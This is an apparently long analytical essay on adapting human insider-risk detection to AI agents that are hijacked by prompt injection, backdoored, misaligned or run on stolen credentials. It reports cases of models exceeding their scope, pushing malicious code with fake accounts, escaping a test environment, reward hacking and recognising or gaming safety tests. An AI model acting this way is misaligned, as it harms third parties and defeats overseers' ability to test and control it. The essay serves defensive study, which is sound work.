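# What human insider-threat detection can teach about detecting subverted AI agents

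## Insiders, AI agents and the work of an insider-risk programme

Insider risk is the risk of harm from people who have a badge, a login or inside knowledge of an organisation, such as employees, contractors and suppliers. Governments and large companies manage this risk through programmes with their own staff, data and routines, and researchers have been collecting cases since 2001. AI agents now have logins too, and some people who work on insider risk have started to ask how much of their practice would catch an agent that turned against the organisation running it.

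The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has the broadest definition of an insider. In *Defining Insider Threats*, it is any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, so nearly every employee counts. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) starts from a similar definition and treats insider risk as the likelihood of harm from such a person together with its impact. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) keeps the word "insider" for someone who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access, or intending to, in ways that could cause harm. This narrower definition is more useful for discussing detection, so here an insider means a person or an AI agent with legitimate access who uses it in ways that harm the organisation.

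That definition does not require malice. CISA distinguishes between employees who negligently ignore rules they know, those who accidentally send a sensitive document to a mistyped address, and those who steal or sabotage on purpose. It also includes insiders who collude with an outsider, and third parties such as vendors.

Legitimate access makes all of these hard to stop. A firewall or password check only tests whether a user is allowed in, and an insider is. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) cites the cases of Terry Childs and Robert Hanssen. Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, needed administrator rights over the city's fibre network for his job, and he used them to deny the city control of parts of it. Hanssen, a senior FBI official, passed counterintelligence to a foreign state, and his post gave him authorised access to such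 material. The defender has to judge whether a permitted action was also proper, which depends on facts that no login system holds. Mika Aalto, a security executive, describes the search as one for "needles in boxes of needles" (quoted in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, 2026).

### The human record

The best-known collection of cases is the CERT Insider Threat Incident Repository at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It grew out of a study sponsored by the US Secret Service, and by 2021 it held more than 3,000 incidents. Gardner and colleagues group the incidents into theft of intellectual property, sabotage of IT systems, fraud, misuse of authorised access, unintentional incidents, espionage and workplace violence. Finance and insurance firms make up 28% of the victims whose industry the researchers recorded,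 and public administration makes up 20%.

The repository includes an incident only if a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. Gardner and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that surveys, synthetic data and anonymised company records all have problems of sensitivity or validity, while court cases supply attacks whose basic facts everyone accepts. The defence is fair, but the rule excludes thieves whom nobody noticed and those whose employers preferred to let them resign quietly. Martin and Mercer remark that the best insiders may never be found, and that organisations tend to treat a lack of evidence of insiders as evidence that there are none. Patterns in the repository therefore describe only people who were caught, and they may have been clumsier than those who were not.

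The repository also has no matching sample of harmless employees. It can show that many insiders had just resigned or lost their jobs, but not how many honest people resigned in the same months. The rule excludes AI agents, since no court can convict one. A comparable record for agents would need a different test for what counts as a case.

Martin and Mercer write that personnel security more broadly relies on established processes and customs, many with only a limited basis in empirical evidence. A practice that works poorly on people is a poor candidate for use on AI agents, so each step needs checking, first for evidence that it works on people and then for whether it suits AI agents.

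### What a programme does

CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation* divides the work into defining, detecting and identifying, assessing, and managing threats. Martin and Mercer split it into measures an organisation takes before trusting someone, measures it takes afterwards, and foundations for both, such as governance and culture. Gardner and colleagues list 22 practices. Most of this work fits into six sequential steps.

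1. Vetting. Before granting access, the employer checks identity, criminal record and work history and, for sensitive posts, looks for debts, psychological vulnerabilities or links to hostile groups.
2. Watching for signs. Managers and colleagues look out for indicators, observable signs held to raise the probability that someone is or will become harmful; the critical-path model, an account of how personal strains build up into a harmful act, is one guide to them.
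3. Baselining. Software builds a baseline, a statistical description of each person's normal behaviour, and often a second one for the peer group of people in the same role.
4. Alerting. The software compares new activity with the baseline and with fixed rules, and sends an alert to an analyst when something crosses a threshold.
5. Investigating. The analyst pulls together logs and personnel information, takes legal advice, and works out whether there is an innocent explanation.
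6. Responding. The organisation cuts off access, limits the damage, deals with the person and tries to learn something for next time.

Gardner and colleagues say that some insiders will succeed despite an insider-risk programme, and present its task as reducing the risk to a level that management has agreed to accept. They also insist that the work belongs to human resources, lawyers, physical security and the owners of the data as much as to the IT department. This matters for AI agents because the steps of a programme use different information. Vetting and watching for signs rely on what an employer knows about a person, much of it in files that don't exist for an agent, while baselining and alerting need little more than a record of activity.

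### How an AI agent comes to hold credentials

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as mail, file systems, databases and code. Surrounding software gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a request, for instance to search a mailbox for unpaid invoices. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model reports that the task is finished. The agent's trace is the record of these calls in order, with their arguments and results.

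The model reaches the database only through the surrounding software, which needs a credential that often belongs to somebody else. According to ISACA's *The unwitting accomplice behind the modern insider threat*, agents in many workplaces run with the same permissions as the employee using them and can act without approval. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, singles out an auto-run setting, which users call "YOLO mode", that turns off the prompts asking a person to confirm each step. Alternatively, an organisation can give an agent its own account, as it might a contractor. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends going further and giving each agent a short-lived identity with permissions for a single task, so that it never inherits all of its user's permissions.

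Some agents arrive without the organisation having decided to deploy them. *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes employees setting up agents on corporate systems without a security review. Other organisations officially give agents access on a very large scale. Pistillo and colleagues report that GenAI.mil, the US Department of War's AI platform, has reached more than 1.3 million users, and that agents staff build on it may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

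### Four causes and their human counterparts

A subverted agent is one that acts against its organisation's interests while using permissions the organisation properly gave it. The definition does not specify the cause, which may be any of several quite different things.

An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it reads, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. An agent that summarises incoming mail, for example, reads whatever strangers send, and the model receives both their messages and the user's request as text. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) traces the weakness to this mixing of instructions and data, which are much more closely mixed in natural language than in ordinary software. The nearest human equivalent is an employee who is deceived into paying a forged invoice or believing a caller posing as the finance director. Pillar Security's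 *The new insider*, a vendor's blog post, describes a hijacked agent as perfectly obedient "to whoever spoke last", so it holds that controls designed to spot disgruntlement or collusion transfer poorly. That seems right for hijacked agents, since they have no grievance to detect.

A backdoored model is one that somebody has altered during training so that it behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears, perhaps a date or a phrase, and then misbehaves. Martin and Mercer cite experiments in which researchers built such models and found that later safety training did not reliably remove the deception. Martin and Mercer also outline how a hostile state might arrange for an unsuspecting organisation to acquire one. The human counterpart is the infiltrator, who joins an organisation already intending to do harm.

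A misaligned agent pursues harmful ends because of how it was trained, with no outside attacker. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares it to an employee who has sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals, which makes it similar to a self-motivated insider. The survey adds that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, but this follows only because it defines misaligned agents as ones that behave well under test. An agent that misbehaves in testing can also be misaligned.

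The evidence for misalignment comes mostly from laboratories. Pistillo and colleagues list experiments in which models blackmailed, sabotaged work, leaked information or tried to copy themselves elsewhere, but caution that behaviour in a deliberately adversarial test may not recur in deployment. Misalignment can also take a more everyday form that involves no hidden purpose. Hayete Gallot, who heads Microsoft's security business, argues that training models to attain results often leads to reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a goal in a way nobody wanted. Firoz (2026) reports in *Microsoft warns AI agents could pose insider security risks to businesses* that Gallot concludes frontier models "cannot be trusted", whoever built them, but does not think they are inherently malicious.

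The remaining cause is credential theft. Mishcon de Reya points out that an attacker who takes over an agent inherits its access to files, passwords and open browser sessions. Sometimes the attacker steers the agent, and sometimes they only copy its key and act under its name, in which case the agent itself has done nothing wrong.

These cases can look the same from the outside. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that a compromised or misdirected agent works under valid credentials, so when it tampers with records or copies out data, the activity appears legitimate.

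In an invented example, an agent in an accounts department reads invoices, updates supplier records and schedules payments. One night the agent's account changes a supplier's bank details and sends €40,000 to the new bank account. Its permissions allow every step.

If an emailed invoice contained a line telling the agent to update the details, the model itself is unchanged. The useful lessons come from dealing with phishing, which means finding the document, finding out who else has read it, and stopping unverified messages from triggering payments. If the model carries a backdoor, that clean-up achieves little because every copy of the model is suspect, and the lessons come from vetting and from checking suppliers. If the agent is misaligned, for example because it learned to clear overdue items by whatever route worked, there is no planted document or trigger to find, and somebody has to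 study how it behaves over many similar tasks. If a thief copied the key, the payment system will show a transfer that is missing from the agent's own trace. Changing the key stops the losses, and nobody needs to examine the model's behaviour.

### The case for the analogy

Paul Martin used to run the British government's centre for protective security, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They first set out their argument in a short RUSI commentary, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*. In both pieces they complain that people who manage human insiders are mostly not thinking about AI, while AI experts are mostly not thinking about insiders.

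Martin and Mercer make a modest case for bringing the two together. An organisation trusts people and AI systems alike by giving them access to things it values. Nobody can predict a person's conduct from the wiring of their brain, or a language model's from its code. Both vary in how trustworthy they are, and both can be manipulated. If they behave in similar ways, methods that work by observing behaviour may carry over from people to models, even though the underlying mechanisms are quite different. Martin and Mercer know the danger of treating machines as people, but they point to biology, where researchers learned to distrust comparisons with humans and later found that other species do share traits once thought to be uniquely human. They also concede that, of the four qualities by which people usually judge trustworthiness, integrity, competence and consistency translate to AI reasonably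 well, but benign intentions translate less clearly.

Martin and Mercer take five variables from case histories of human insiders. Intentionality is how deliberately the insider does harm. External influence is how far an outsider manipulates, directs or coerces the insider. Covertness is the degree of concealment. Timing is whether the inclination to do harm first develops before or after joining. Access is how much the insider can reach without having to engineer more access. Martin and Mercer acknowledge that the variables overlap, since hiding something usually implies meaning to do it. The causes of subversion have little in common on the first four variables.

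| | Hijacked | Backdoored | Misaligned | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Lies with whoever planted the text | Lies with whoever altered the training | Disputed; the tendency comes out of training | Lies with the thief |
| External influence | Yes, during the task | Yes, before deployment | None | Yes, an outsider acts directly |
| Covertness | Depends on the planted instructions | High until the trigger appears | Ranges from open blunder to concealment | Depends on the thief |
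| Timing | After deployment | Before deployment | Usually before, though it may show only later | After deployment |

An agent's access does not show which cause applies, because in each case the agent starts with the access it already has. That access tends to grow, though. Employees keep old permissions when they change jobs, which security staff call privilege creep. Martin and Mercer suggest that an agent might persuade a manager to grant it more access by claiming that it cannot otherwise finish its work.

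The human record is most useful on timing. Most known human insiders turned after joining, and planned infiltration is less common. Martin and Mercer suggest that a deployed AI system could also turn, through exposure to new data, repeated changes to its instructions by well-meaning developers, or deliberate interference. Nobody knows whether the proportions will be similar for AI. In 2025 they could point to only a few laboratory studies and a Chinese robot that persuaded twelve others to leave their stations. Their view that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones is also a prediction, based on AI's speed, capacity for data and strangeness. The one advantage they mention for detection is that a model can be put through any number of automated tests.

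Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, put the analogy more strongly. They call the risk from AI models in sensitive government posts "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose, because models have authorised access and can use it to do damage. The harm may well be the same, but it does not follow that the same methods would find the culprit. It is harder to dispute their observation that most US insider-risk policies refer to "a person" or "personnel" and so do not cover agents. CISA revised its main guide in September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive but not AI's wider role in insider incidents.

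Industry has moved faster. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, urged companies to treat AI models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. Nine days later, Abdo (2026) used the same idea to introduce new Microsoft security products in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*. This commercial use helps explain how quickly the phrase has spread, though it does not make the idea wrong.

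### Objections from two directions

Some critics think that talk of insiders makes the problem sound newer than it is. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The model may not be your biggest risk* that a mediocre model with broad permission to change things can do more damage than a stronger model with tight restrictions. On this view, an organisation should fix its permissions first and worry about the character of its agents later, if at all.

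The two camps have interpreted the same incident in opposite ways. During a security exercise in 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and compromised production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lorica says that calling the models rogue explains little, since the testers had switched off the safety filters and network isolation was weaker than they assumed. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* cites the same events as a reason to treat agents as insiders, limiting their access and monitoring what they do.

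Lorica is right that the configuration explains how the models got out, but it doesn't explain why they kept going. Tighter permissions can only achieve so much, because the accounts agent has to be able to pay suppliers to be useful. Somebody then has to tell proper payments from improper ones, which is the insider problem again. Still, the incident fits the definition of an insider poorly, because the models exploited a software flaw and entered systems that nobody had opened to them, as an outside attacker would.

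Gekker and colleagues, from RAND, the security company Irregular and several other organisations, describe that mixture in a broad agenda for AI security. In a part on how an AI system might attack the infrastructure that hosts it, they write that agents inside an organisation combine "the hard parts of both" insider and outsider threats. Agents hold broad and finely divided permissions, as employees do, and can act on a scale that could overwhelm methods depending on human labour, as outside attackers can. Existing defences tend to assume either many users with little access or a few trusted users with a lot, and a large population of agents with real authority fits neither assumption.

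They give another reason to doubt borrowed methods. Organisations often require a second person to approve a sensitive action, which works because two people have different knowledge and make different mistakes. Two agents trained on similar data are likely to miss the same things and be fooled by the same planted text. If a human has to give every approval instead, they may tire and start approving actions without checking them. These arguments rest on expert judgement, without measurements, and some of the team have a stake in the outcome. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing, and another co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for agents. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The argument about scale does not depend on trusting the team, however. Investigating one employee takes skilled people a lot of time, and an organisation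 may have far more agent sessions than employees.

### Measuring a detector

Detector performance matters at this scale, and a few measures of it recur throughout the research. Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 harmful sessions and 10 of 100 harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful sessions flagged, here 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions flagged, here 10%. Precision is the share of alerts that are true, here 80 out of 90, or about 89%. Precision depends on prevalence, the share of sessions that are harmful, so it drops steeply when harmful sessions are rare, even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

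Many detectors produce a suspicion score, and the user decides how high it must be to raise an alert. AUROC evaluates the scores without fixing that threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but a security team can't use it alone to predict how many alerts it will get.

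Recall is the hardest of these to measure for human insiders, because the total has to include insider threats nobody caught. With AI agents, testers can stage harmful sessions and count how many the detector misses, but only for the kinds of harm they thought to stage.

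## Vetting before access is granted

Vetting happens before there is any activity to monitor, so an employer has to judge a candidate from records, references and tests. Gardner and colleagues recommend looking for criminal convictions, running a credit check, confirming qualifications and past jobs, and asking former employers how the candidate dealt with problems at work. They also recommend checking contractors as thoroughly as staff, doing more extensive checks for riskier posts, and considering a new check when someone moves into a riskier post.

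### What background checks find in people

Intelligence agencies look for more than this. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) lists the personal predispositions that recur in cases of espionage, sabotage and workplace violence: medical or psychiatric disorders that affect judgement, such as alcoholism; difficulty getting on with others; a history of breaking rules; contact with criminals or adversaries; and unusual travel. John Walker, who later spied for the Soviet Union, had a burglary arrest on his record when he joined the military, which a judge had offered him as an alternative to jail.

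A check of this kind can stop some insiders. Gardner and colleagues describe a contractor who used a system administrator's access to obtain confidential data on millions of a client's customers. The contractor's firm had told the client it had run a background check. Investigators later found that the contractor had a criminal history of illegally accessing protected computers. A proper check would have turned this up.

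The traits are far more common than malicious insiders. Shaw and Sellers say that only a small minority of people who have them go on to harm an employer, and then only after further stress. A past arrest is also a poor warning sign, because arrests are common in the general population. Shaw and Sellers cite an early study of people who attacked computer systems in US critical infrastructure, 30% of whom had significant prior violations, including arrests. Gardner and colleagues report that 30% of IT saboteurs had an arrest history, and compare this with a 2011 study which found that 30% of all American adults have been arrested by the age of 23.

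If 1,000 people apply for a job and one of them would become a saboteur, rejecting everyone with an arrest record would exclude about 300 people and leave a 70% chance of letting the saboteur through. Rejecting 300 applicants at random would work just as well. Arrests are also weaker evidence than convictions that someone broke the law. Gardner and colleagues call the use of arrest data "legally and scientifically questionable" for now, though they allow that the comparison might look different within particular occupations.

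Research on spies often lacks a comparison group too. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 of whom had difficulties with alcohol. Without a matching group of loyal colleagues, it is hard to tell whether that rate is unusual. Nine of the 24 reported drinking more while they were spying, which no check at hiring could have detected.

Timing limits vetting even more. Most known insiders turned after joining, so there was often no hostile intention to find when they were checked. One executive in the CERT files, who had been convicted of stealing from earlier employers, told a shipping company that he had reformed. He spent years earning its trust, then defrauded it of more than $500,000 in his last two years there. Infiltrators are the exception. For example, SpyCloud, a security vendor, describes North Korean workers applying for remote IT jobs under stolen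 or invented identities. A careful identity check has a reasonable chance of stopping infiltrators because they are already lying when they apply.

### An agent's papers

Martin and Mercer look for AI counterparts to the checks used to vet people. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, is a little like a CV. The place where a developer built the model is like a nationality, and the model's training data is like the company a person keeps. Models have no criminal records, though Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could keep them. They admit that none of the human checks maps directly onto an AI system, and knowing a model's origin is no substitute for knowing how it behaves.

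An inventory of the agent's parts is more practical. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* proposes an "agent bill of materials", modelled on the component lists that software firms already keep. It would record the model's version, the source of any fine-tuning data (data used to train it further for a particular purpose), its standing instructions, the initial contents of its memory, and every connected tool with its permissions. Many entries would include a hash, a short code computed from a file so that altering the file changes the code. An organisation could then confirm that the agent it is about to switch on is the one it reviewed. The bill of materials is not yet an agreed standard.

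A matching hash only proves that nobody has swapped the file since someone computed the hash. If an attacker poisoned the training data before that, the backdoored model will still match. The survey cites work by Wan and colleagues in which as few as 100 poisoned training examples let an attacker use a trigger phrase to manipulate a model's answers on later tasks. Customers of closed models can't compute a hash at all and would have to rely on a certificate from the provider, much as the client took the contractor's background check on trust.

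Reviewing an agent's instructions and tools probably finds more problems. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. When such an agent starts up, it loads a written description of each tool into the text the model reads. A malicious supplier can hide instructions there that may hijack the agent before its user types anything. In a preliminary study of hundreds of open-source MCP servers (the programs that supply the tools), Hou and colleagues found hidden instructions of this kind in 5% and authentication flaws that would let someone reuse an access token without permission in 43%.

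But reading the descriptions is not enough. In one incident the survey cites, a compromised email tool blind-copied outgoing messages to an attacker for a long time before anyone noticed. If the accounts agent in the earlier example had used that tool, a reviewer would have needed to compare the messages the agent asked to send with those the tool actually sent to notice the extra recipient.

### Testing the candidate

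An employer can interview a person only a few times, but testers can put a model through the same situation thousands of times, wiping the record of each attempt and changing one detail to see whether it affects the model's behavior. They can also plant instructions in the model's incoming mail and count how often it follows them, or give it a goal it can reach only by breaking a rule.

The results can be informative, and they can reveal faults that a job reference would usually leave out. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that the model had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for resisting prompt injection. Anthropic also warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analysis of its internal workings indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive.

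Within weeks, AISI saw this kind of behaviour first-hand. It had given Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

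Nine in 43 is about 21%, so a tester who ran the challenge once would have had roughly a four-in-five chance of seeing no violation. Ten runs would have raised the chance of seeing at least one to about 90%. But if an agent misbehaves only one time in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching it at least once, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. Testers can repeat a test that many times on a model, which would be impractical with a person. These figures assume that the test situation is as likely to provoke the behaviour as the real one.

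Software also helps people read the results. In an investigation of four other incidents, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Good scores against hijacking warrant some caution, because benchmarks contain only attacks that somebody has already thought of, and attackers can see which ones fail and try something else. Martin and Mercer also note that models trained to follow instructions closely tend to be easier to manipulate. An organisation that picks the most compliant model may therefore be picking the one most likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

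### Searching for backdoors

Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding backdoors, because a backdoored model behaves normally until it meets the trigger. Testers might guess an obvious trigger, but they can't try every possibility. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences, and the trigger might instead be a date or a combination of circumstances. A clean result from any feasible number of attempts is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

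The alternative is to use interpretability methods, which look inside the model, to search for patterns of activity that a backdoor might leave. These methods work best on what researchers have seen before. Rose and colleagues studied a related problem, secret cooperation between agents, by training simple detectors on the agents' internal activity. The survey reports that the detectors achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.00 on the kinds of collusion used to build them, but did much worse when conditions changed. A backdoor detector could easily have the same weakness, since an attacker can choose a new design.

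Limited access to a model's internals is a further obstacle. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that methods for examining them exist, but "the access to run" those methods does not. An organisation with the right skills can inspect an open-weight model that it downloads, but if it rents a closed model, it has to trust that the provider has inspected it.

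The different checks therefore cover different causes, and none of them covers everything.

| | Hijacked | Backdoored | Misaligned | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of model and components | Shows which suppliers could plant instructions | Catches a swapped model, but not one poisoned before its release | Gives the developer's own findings, if published | Shows which components handle keys |
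| Tests before deployment | Estimate how often known attacks work | Usually miss it | Find tendencies that appear under test | Find nothing |
| Backdoor search | Finds nothing | May find it, given access to the model's internals | May find related signs, but is not designed to | Finds nothing |
| Review of instructions and tools | Finds instructions planted in tools, but not in later documents | Usually misses it | Finds badly worded goals that invite shortcuts | Finds weak authentication and excessive permissions |

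Vetting is least effective against stolen credentials, because the thief is never vetted. It can only make credentials harder to steal and less useful once stolen.

### Frozen versions and replacements

People change after an employer vets them. They run into debt, fall out with a manager or meet a recruiter from a foreign intelligence service. An organisation that holds its own copy of a model can avoid part of this problem by freezing the version it tested. Every copy it runs will then be identical to the one that passed, even months later.

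Even if the model is frozen, the material an agent reads keeps changing. Every invoice the accounts agent opens could contain planted instructions, so a thoroughly vetted agent could be acting for an attacker within a minute of starting. If an agent keeps a memory between tasks, a document it read last week may also affect what it does today.

Organisations also update models to improve them, and an update replaces the vetted model with a new one that has the same name and permissions. Martin and Mercer warn that an upgrade can introduce new risks into a deployed system if it gets less scrutiny than the original. Even a small change made without malice can do this. Qi and colleagues, whose work the survey cites, found that fine-tuning a model on harmless tasks can weaken its safety training.

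Gardner and colleagues' advice on moving people into riskier posts applies well to AI agents, and is much easier to follow with them. An organisation can rerun its whole set of tests whenever somebody changes the model, its instructions or its tools, and compare the results with the previous version's. If the organisation rents the model, it relies on the provider to fix versions and announce updates so that it knows when the model has changed.

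### Behaviour at interview

All this testing assumes that a model behaves in tests roughly as it will at work. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, makes that assumption harder to defend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) draws on tests of models before their release. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of the episodes of one test a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

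The number is striking, but a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. It would also help to know how often the model suspects a test during real work, because if it always does, the suspicion cannot help it tell tests from real work.

Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to behaviour, in which an investigator examines the model's internal activity during an audit and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts reached the threshold, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how far, or even in which direction, the awareness changed what the model did. The complaint is reasonable, because an organisation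 deciding whether to trust the results needs to know whether the model was hiding something or just being more careful than usual.

The trend extends beyond one company. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the research lab Neo Research found that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could detect when they were being evaluated.

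Some job applicants are punctual and polite at interview but surly from the second week, and one small experiment suggests that an AI model may likewise behave better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, sometimes telling them that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Telling them this reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, the comparison covers a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Even so, they suggest that an update can change how a model responds to testing as well as how it behaves otherwise, so a fall in misconduct between versions might partly reflect better recognition of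 tests.

A larger comparison from OpenAI points the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations during real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. The correct objective and an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The models seem to have misunderstood what the tests were for, rather than behaved better in order to pass them.

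The two results may be compatible. Peralice's added line revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a fair hint about the objective, whereas a bare statement that this is a test reveals little about what is being measured. If so, testers should worry less about whether a model has noticed the test and more about whether it has worked out what they are looking for. Human interviewers have a similar problem with questions about honesty, because candidates can easily tell which answer is wanted.

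Researchers can try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, which interviewers can't do with a human candidate. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment that suppressed the model's internal signals of test awareness and of sensitivity to monitoring. The model then cooperated more with misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Some of its good conduct in tests therefore seems to have depended on those signals. But the intervention changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to test awareness alone.

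Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when investigators revisited the AISI incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the difference.

### Can testing find an "agentic insider"?

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* uses the term "agentic insider" for misaligned agents that it considers undetectable before deployment. This claim rests on defining them as agents that behave well under test. The definition doesn't show how many misaligned agents fit it, just as defining a perfect spy as someone who always passes vetting wouldn't show how many spies are perfect.

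The definition also supports a narrower conclusion than the survey draws. It concerns how the agent behaves, so it rules out finding the problem by watching behaviour in those tests. Examining the model's internals before deployment might still reveal it, and the survey recommends interpretability for dormant backdoors, which it counts as one form of agentic insider. Passing also depends on which tests are run. An agent that passes 50 tests about email may fail one about payments.

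The remaining empirical question is how many misaligned agents would pass the tests that organisations actually run. Experiments with deliberately backdoored models show that such agents can exist, but they don't measure how often ordinary training produces them.

The AISI incident is evidence that some misaligned agents fail vetting. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. So a model can suspect that it is being tested and misbehave anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence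 of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because the original incident took place during an evaluation and involved real people.

Good behaviour in a test deserves less weight than bad behaviour. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* argues that behavioural tests are weakest at detecting hidden objectives and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, and the Fable 5.2 result gives some reason to expect this problem to grow. Hsu and Arnesen's finding that models behaved better in real use than in tests is mildly reassuring, but averages over six models can't rule out a rare agent that behaves worse in real use. The survey is probably right that a clean test record cannot prove an agent safe, but it has not shown that testing is useless against misaligned agents, and recent evidence suggests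 it is not.

The survey's category also includes agents that drift after deployment as their memories fill with unrepresentative or hostile material. These agents are hard to vet because, like most human insiders, they have not yet turned when the vetting takes place. Testers can still try to estimate how easily they would. The survey cites simulations by Lam and colleagues in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, a figure it treats as a rough order of magnitude. An organisation could run an agent through that many simulated interactions before giving it any access, which no employer could ask of an applicant.

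## Signs of motive and state of mind

Vetting can only find problems that already exist, and most known insiders turned after joining, so programmes also ask managers and colleagues to watch for signs that someone is moving towards harm. Many of these concern a person's private life and mood, such as money trouble, a feud with a supervisor or a demotion taken badly. The best-known guide to these signs is the critical-path model, which the clinical psychologist Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers set out in 2015.

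### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers describe four stages before a hostile act. First, a person arrives with predispositions, the traits that vetting looks for. Second, they face stressors, which may be personal (a death in the family), professional (a poor performance review) or financial. Even a happy event counts if it takes effort to adjust to. Third, they show concerning behaviour, such as arguments with colleagues, repeated lateness, security violations or unreported foreign travel. Fourth, the organisation responds badly, either by ignoring the behaviour or by reacting so harshly that the person becomes angrier. The hostile act itself usually takes preparation, such as acquiring skills, recruiting help or rehearsing, and other people may notice some of this.

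According to Shaw and Sellers, these factors accumulate in roughly that order, and the risk rises as they do. Very few employees show all of them, and even those who do may never cause harm, because a change in circumstances or a sensible manager can prevent it.

One of their examples is Benedict Arnold, the American general who changed sides during the Revolutionary War. Arnold had a history of fights, arrests and smuggling, and he knew many British officials. He then suffered war injuries, lawsuits, career setbacks and money trouble. He insulted the members of his court martial, sent Congress a petulant letter and approached the French for a loan. George Washington reprimanded him but apparently did not realise how disaffected he was, and did not worry when Arnold asked suspicious questions about American spies.

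The story fits the model closely, but anyone who knows it ends in betrayal can pick out incidents that seem to lead there. Many other officers must have had wounds, debts and quarrels and stayed loyal.

### Where the percentages come from

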